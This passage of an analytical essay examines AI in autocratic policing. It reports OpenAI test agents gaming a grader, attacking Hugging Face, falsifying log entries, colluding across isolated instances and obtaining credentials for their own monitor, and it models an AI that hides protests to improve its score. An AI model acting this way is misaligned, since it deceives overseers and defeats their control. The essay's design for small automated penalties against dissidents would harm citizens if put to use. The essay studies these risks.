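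Neither result transfers easily to fines and travel bans. Kalyvas's mechanism is weaker here because people do not usually join an armed rebellion over a fine, and most citizens of a peaceful autocracy have no armed group to turn to for protection. But a fine also does not destroy a village's ability to resist, the way shelling might. Still, the research shows that wrongful punishment does not always backfire.

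Pan offers a simpler explanation than Truex's. She thinks backlash depends on how many people repression affects and how much it disrupts their daily lives. China's Covid lockdowns made life worse for a large share of the population, and nationwide protests followed in November 2022. If only a small group suffers from false alarms while most people notice less street crime, she doubts there will be much opposition. This fits Moscow too, where the errors fell on people the public had no particular reason to distrust.

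It also helps explain why officials tolerate so many false positives. Local Chinese officials' careers suffer if a protest breaks out, but the people they confine by mistake can seldom do much to them. Pan says that the authorities therefore accept even mass internment. The officials in Zhengzhou were unlucky that their abuse became a national scandal. The anger builds over years and across many districts, and Beijing suffers much of the damage. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the result as "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control until there is a backlash and the central government suddenly loosens it.

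The lockdowns are imperfect evidence, however. People protested against confinement in general, including confinement that the rules required, so the protests do not show how much of the anger came from false red codes. The protests also did not bring down the government.

### Fewer errors, or one enormous error

Roberts told Truex that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash and so make the system stronger. Moscow's experience makes this plausible. Many of the complaints there were about frozen screens, requests at night and fines for bedridden people, all of which a more capable AI could have avoided. Most of the remaining fines would have gone to people who had broken quarantine, and those people would have received less sympathy.

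But officials may use better software to catch more suspects instead of sparing innocent people. A police chief who accepts 1,000 wrongful arrests a year could lower the decision threshold so that the number stays at 1,000 but fewer plotters are missed. Pan wondered whether more efficient AI would reduce false positives at all. Because threats are rare, there could also be many false alarms unless the software is extremely accurate.

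Removing human reviewers can make the worst case much worse, even if it reduces errors overall. If many clerks make a million decisions a year and each clerk is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they wrongly punish about 10,000 people, scattered across the country and over the year. Suppose one program makes those decisions instead. It normally makes no errors, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone installs a faulty rule that punishes everyone by mistake. The program also averages 10,000 wrongful punishments a year, but in most years it makes none, and in about one year in a hundred it wrongly punishes a million people, possibly on the same morning.

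By Pan's reasoning, the program is more dangerous to the ruler in that one year than the clerks ever are. The victims would also know that many others had suffered the same thing, so each could expect others to join a protest, which matters a great deal in Kuran's model. A thousand people each unfairly fined by a different clerk would have less reason to expect others to join them.

A government could reduce this danger by trying each new rule on a small part of the population first. If a rule still went wrong, an AI that read complaints as they arrived could detect the fault within minutes, and the software could refund a million fines as quickly as it had issued them. But officials would have to admit the error, and faster detection may not give them a reason to do so. Moscow's information technology department denied making any mistakes despite plenty of complaints, and Australia's government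 persisted despite adverse rulings from its own tribunal.

The ruler is also safer if a faulty rule affects a group that most people dislike or never meet. A million wrongful fines across Moscow would be a crisis, but the same number of wrongful travel bans in a distrusted minority region might bring no protest elsewhere, and officials could call them a security success. Even with a more accurate system, the danger to the ruler from such errors would still depend partly on who the victims are.

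### Penalties too small to fight

According to www1.ru's *Cameras in Moscow have become smarter* (2026), the city's roughly 3,700 traffic cameras produced almost 37.7 million fines in 2025, while people increasingly just set up, supervised and maintained the system. The site is not a strong source and gives no error rate. If 1 per cent of the fines were wrong, that would be about 1,000 wrongful fines a day. A driver might pay a small wrongful fine because an appeal would take longer than earning the money.

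A government could punish political behaviour in the same way. Instead of arresting someone who shares an exile's videos, it could slow her internet connection, delay her passport or charge her a little more for the metro. Her neighbours would have no arrest to film. Computer systems would impose the penalties, so the state would need few policemen as long as the software followed its instructions.

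Small penalties can deter people if they are nearly certain to follow. A 1 per cent chance of a 1,000-rouble fine costs an offender 10 roubles on average, half as much as a certain fine of 20 roubles. Older police states could not collect 20 roubles for every forbidden remark, because catching the offender and processing the fine would have cost far more. An AI that read everyone's messages might make such small fines worthwhile, and could estimate how large a penalty each person would accept without complaining.

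Such a system would work less well against committed activists, who will simply pay the 20 roubles. It might do more to discourage people with only a mild interest in politics, who might otherwise have joined a protest once it looked safe. Its mistakes would also be harder to detect, because someone wrongly charged 20 roubles might never ask why. Moscow learned about its faulty quarantine fines because people thought 4,000 roubles was worth a complaint.

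## Could an autonomous security system become a danger to its ruler?

Face-matching programs have no aims of their own, so we can learn very little from studies of them about whether an AI that ran a security agency would act against its ruler. Better evidence comes from American companies' 2026 tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

### Harari's warning to dictators

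In 2018 Harari expected AI to obey its masters. By 2024, when he published *Nexus*, a history of information networks, he had changed his mind. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens. He thinks a dictator who embraces AI is taking on a subordinate that will be far more powerful than the dictator.

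In a dictatorship, one man makes the decisions, so whoever controls what he hears controls the state. Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* quotes Harari as saying that an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, while in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one person. According to SuperSummary's *Nexus*, Harari considers dictators the likely "weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

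The emperor Tiberius came close to this kind of capture. He left Rome in AD 26 and later settled on Capri, and Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of the news that reached him. But in 31, according to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent him a letter warning of a plot, and he had Sejanus executed. To capture a ruler this way, an AI would have to control nearly everything he hears, including what his relatives tell him.

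Harari also thinks dictators are easy to manipulate because they are paranoid, though paranoia could also make them harder to manipulate. A paranoid ruler may believe a false report that his best general is plotting against him, but he is also likely to keep several rival secret services and to suspect the AI itself.

### What each step requires

Most of Harari's argument works even if AI has no goals of its own. That limits the force of an objection from a reviewer in Barcelona City Council's *Nexus*, who says Harari gives AI an agency and intent it doesn't have, since even advanced AI depends on goals that people set.

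| Step in the argument | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The ruler learns about the country only through the AI | Dependence on the AI |
| What he learns is false | An AI that optimises the wrong measure |
| The AI obstructs people who try to correct it | An AI that optimises the wrong measure, if correction would lower its score |
| The ruler cannot switch it off | Dependence on the AI |
| The AI uses the ruler to get something it wants | An AI with goals of its own |

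The first four steps could leave a ruler isolated and misinformed, which may be enough to make him lose his position. Only the last step turns him into a puppet, and it has the least evidence.

A regime can come to depend on an AI while it is working perfectly. In a talk on archive.tw, Harari says that the only thing missing for an algorithmic takeover is enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up. If the system does well for five years, the ministry will probably dismiss its human analysts and stop paying its informers. Nobody will then be left who can tell whether the system is still doing well. Business Today's *Sapiens author warns* reports that Harari fears something similar for everyone, a "collective dementia" in which people no longer understand the systems that govern them.

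Dependence also makes a suspicious ruler slower to act. Let q be the chance that the AI will turn out to be out of control, L what the ruler would lose if it were, and C the cost of managing without it. He should switch it off when

q > C/L.

Suppose L is 100. While the old analysts are still employed, C might be 2, so the ruler should switch the system off once he thinks the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. If the analysts have gone and C is 30, he should keep it running until he thinks the chance is above 30 per cent. He now has good reason to tolerate much more alarming behaviour from the AI, even though it is no more trustworthy than before.

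### A system rewarded for quiet

Suppose an interior ministry puts an AI in charge of policing a province. It rewards the AI for a low number of reported protests and also has it write the reports. If u is the number of protests that would happen without any policing, p the share the AI prevents and h the share of the rest that it leaves out, the ruler reads about

u(1 − p)(1 − h)

protests. With u at 100, an honest system that prevents a fifth of them reports 80. A system that prevents none and hides half reports 50, so it gets the better score.

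The system could learn to misreport unrest without anyone programming it to. It might start by recording a noisy queue outside a bank as a consumer dispute, which is defensible. This improves its score, so further training makes such choices more likely. A year later, it might record a march of 500 people as traffic congestion.

Meanwhile the ruler concludes from the figures that he can safely raise the price of bread. If protests then grow by 10 per cent a month, there will be about 314 a month after a year, and the system will have to hide 84 per cent of them to keep reporting 50. Overthrowing the ruler is not one of the system's goals, but he may not learn of the unrest until the crowd reaches his palace. Deccan Herald, reviewing *Nexus*, calls this the autocrat's version of the alignment problem, in which a powerful system does harm because its goals differ, perhaps only slightly, from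 what people need.

A human governor with the same incentives as an AI system would also hide protests, as Chinese officials have long done with other bad news. But governors lie in different ways and to different degrees, so a minister can catch some lies by comparing provinces. If one AI system ran every province, it might hide the same kinds of protest everywhere, and comparing provinces would not expose the omissions.

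The obvious remedy is to have one system do the policing and another count the protests. The ministry would reward the second for matching what human inspectors found in towns chosen at random. This would work as long as the policing system couldn't find out where the inspectors were going. If it could, it might clear the streets of those towns and leave the rest alone.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

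In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and one that OpenAI used only internally did most of the damage.

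Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

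Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway by fooling the program that marked their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The agents resembled the imaginary system in the province in another way. They wrongly believed that the marking program would read the record of their actions, and at least a fifth of those the investigators studied showed an interest in tampering with that record. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators checked contained false entries, all of them small. As far as Wijk and colleagues could see, the agents meant to deceive the marking program, not people, but people investigating an incident would rely on the same records.

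OpenAI's training had probably encouraged some of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but instead broke into the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for succeeding. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

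All this is strong evidence that agents can do serious harm by pursuing the wrong measure, but weaker evidence that they have goals of their own. Some agents, however, ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. That doesn't fit the simple picture of a program maximising its score. The investigators describe a general inclination among the agents to help their "peers", which nobody at OpenAI had asked for. Amodei thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text, and this could be an example.

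These were tests of hacking, so the task itself involved breaking into systems, and a system that only summarised police reports would have fewer means of doing harm. But a system that ran a security agency would also need powerful tools and access to many networks. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

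### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the behaviour sooner. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced it to May, more than two months before the break-in, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios reports that around the end of May an OpenAI team saw one agent using the improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the agents, but they decided they did not need to stop the test.

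The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

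That discovery came 23 days after the alarm. Near the end of this period, on 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. This would worry a security ministry, because an agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to catch it.

### Would a secretive state find out sooner?

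In some ways a secret service is better placed than a company. It can cut a system off from every outside network without upsetting customers, its officers are used to suspecting their colleagues, and it can give inspectors access to everything. OpenAI let the outside investigators see more than a thousand unedited records, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what the investigators published.

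But someone who notices a fault has to report it. The staff who saw the alarm on 27 June let the test continue, although they risked much less by stopping it than an officer would by switching off the president's favourite project. The officer might lose his career if the alarm turned out to be false, and even if it was real, his superiors might ask why he had recommended the system.

OpenAI's mistake also had a victim that could complain in public. Without Hugging Face, the company might have taken longer to learn how far its agents had gone. A security system that hid protests from the ruler would also have victims, but they would be citizens, and the same system might be reading their complaints. Foreigners can sometimes force a secretive state to admit a failure. The Soviet government acknowledged the Chernobyl accident two days after the explosion, once Swedish instruments had detected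 the radiation. Foreigners might likewise discover an AI that attacked their networks, but they would have nothing to detect if it misreported unrest in a distant province.

Publicity also helps others find their own failures. Anthropic and Meta admitted theirs in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. If a Chinese or Russian agency kept such an incident secret, the next agency would probably have to discover the problem for itself.

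Finding out why a system misbehaved is harder than finding out that it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR would want to know, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would reliably work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. A dictator could order one, but the investigators would need to be free to blame his ministry.

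A secretive state would therefore probably learn of such failures later than OpenAI did, unless it limited its systems so strictly that few failures occurred. Its ruler would learn of them even later, and the state might never tell the public. The evidence for this is indirect, since no security ministry has published an account of its experience.

### Soldiers who never refuse

But relying on people is also dangerous for a ruler. Ceauşescu's army went over to the crowd on 22 December 1989, the day after he lost control of a rally. Harari told Spotmedia that the Securitate, Ceauşescu's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height, but they did not save him once the soldiers had changed sides. Machines that did the soldiers' work would have no relatives in the crowd, which is why Amodei's fear of AI-enabled repression is so serious. Harari shares that fear and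 says he is more afraid of surveillance empires run by millions of AIs than of a single rebellious computer.

The two dangers can be compared. Let c be the yearly chance of a crisis in which the ruler orders his forces to shoot, r the chance that they refuse, and m the yearly chance that he loses control of an AI that has replaced them. Assuming that either would finish him, the AI is safer for him if

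m < cr.

If such a crisis comes once in 20 years and the army refuses one time in five, the chance of a refusal in any given year, cr, is 1 per cent. The AI would then be the better choice if the ruler lost control of it less than once a century on average.

The ruler would struggle to find out whether the system met that standard. To be 95 per cent confident that m was below 1 per cent, he would need to see about 300 years of operation without a failure. Running the system in 300 districts for one year would not be equivalent, because copies of one model share its faults. Human soldiers tend to refuse orders unit by unit, which gives a ruler some warning and perhaps time to bring in other units, whereas forces that all ran on the same model might fail together.

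Good behavior in calm years would also be poor evidence of how the system would behave in a crisis. Amodei notes that models can behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem that arises in training may not show up in tests or small-scale use. But he rejects the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague theory for proof and wrongly assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal.

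If he is right about where models get their motives, a model might also refuse an order to shoot unarmed people for the reasons a soldier would, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about why that is wrong. The ruler could probably train much of this reluctance out of it, but he would have to do so before the crisis, and he couldn't be sure it had worked until he gave the order.

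### China's "controllable" AI

Rulers have a motive to keep control of their AI, and Chinese leaders often talk about the need for such control. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In November 2024 he and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

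These statements make it unlikely that Beijing would hand its security services to AI without thinking about the danger, but they don't show that Beijing knows how to prevent it. OpenAI also wanted to control its agents. The Chinese word for "controllable" also covers several concerns. In April 2025 Xi called for AI hardware and software that were "independent and controllable", largely meaning that foreigners could not cut China off from them. A company can meet that demand by using Chinese chips, and satisfy the censors with a chatbot that avoids politics, while having little idea what its agents will do when given an impossible task.

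The party has always spread surveillance among many organisations, and this habit may protect it better than its slogans do. It is used to dividing the work, so it has little reason to trust one program with all of it. But those organisations need many people, and replacing people is one of the main attractions of AI.

### Can the ruler keep AI as an adviser?

A cautious ruler could let AI advise but not act. It would read messages and suggest suspects, and officers would decide whom to arrest. If the system went wrong, the police would still be under human control.

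Keeping people in control of punishment may be hard. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* reports Harari's observation that in war people still pull the trigger, but AI increasingly selects the targets. An officer who receives 500 names a day has about a minute for each in an eight-hour shift. He will probably approve nearly all of them, so the arrangement will differ little from automatic punishment.

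Keeping AI advisory also doesn't address the main part of Harari's argument, which is about advice. An adviser that controls what the ruler hears doesn't need to command troops, because the ruler will command them on its behalf. Limiting AI to advice therefore protects a ruler against a system that takes control of the police, but not against one that misleads him, whether to improve its score or merely to please him.

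For that, the ruler needs other sources of information. Comparing answers from several copies of the model depends on the copies being unable to communicate, which OpenAI also assumed about its 1,200 agents. Using models from different companies would be somewhat safer, and relying on people who report to him without using AI would be safer still. Antonia's letter reached Tiberius because she had her own way of getting it to him.

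### Engineers and foreign suppliers

A ruler can lose control of a security system that always follows its instructions if an engineer can change those instructions. The engineer could, for example, tell the system to ignore a certain general's telephone calls while the general organised a coup. This danger is separate from that of a disobedient AI, and much older. Better alignment would not help the ruler here, because the system would be doing what it was told. The ruler would do better to require two people to approve every change and to keep a record of changes that neither of them could alter.

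Foreign suppliers can do similar things. A government that rents its AI from a company abroad sends that company its questions, which may reveal whom it fears. The supplier can also change the model in an update or withdraw it. A downloaded model mostly avoids these problems, but its supplier could still have trained it, for example, to play down unrest around mines that the supplier's country owns. A small state without its own AI experts would be unlikely to notice, and even a large state might miss a slight bias.

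A ruler may be unable to tell these losses apart. Suppose he discovers that a large strike never appeared in his reports. The system may have hidden it to improve its score, an engineer may have deleted it, or the last update from abroad may have changed what counts as a strike. The system's records might not show which happened, since the agents at OpenAI falsified some of theirs and obtained administrator credentials. An entry under an administrator's name could have been made by the administrator or by the AI. A ruler who has spent his life looking for traitors will probably suspect the engineers first, and if he arrests them wrongly, he loses the people who could have repaired the system.
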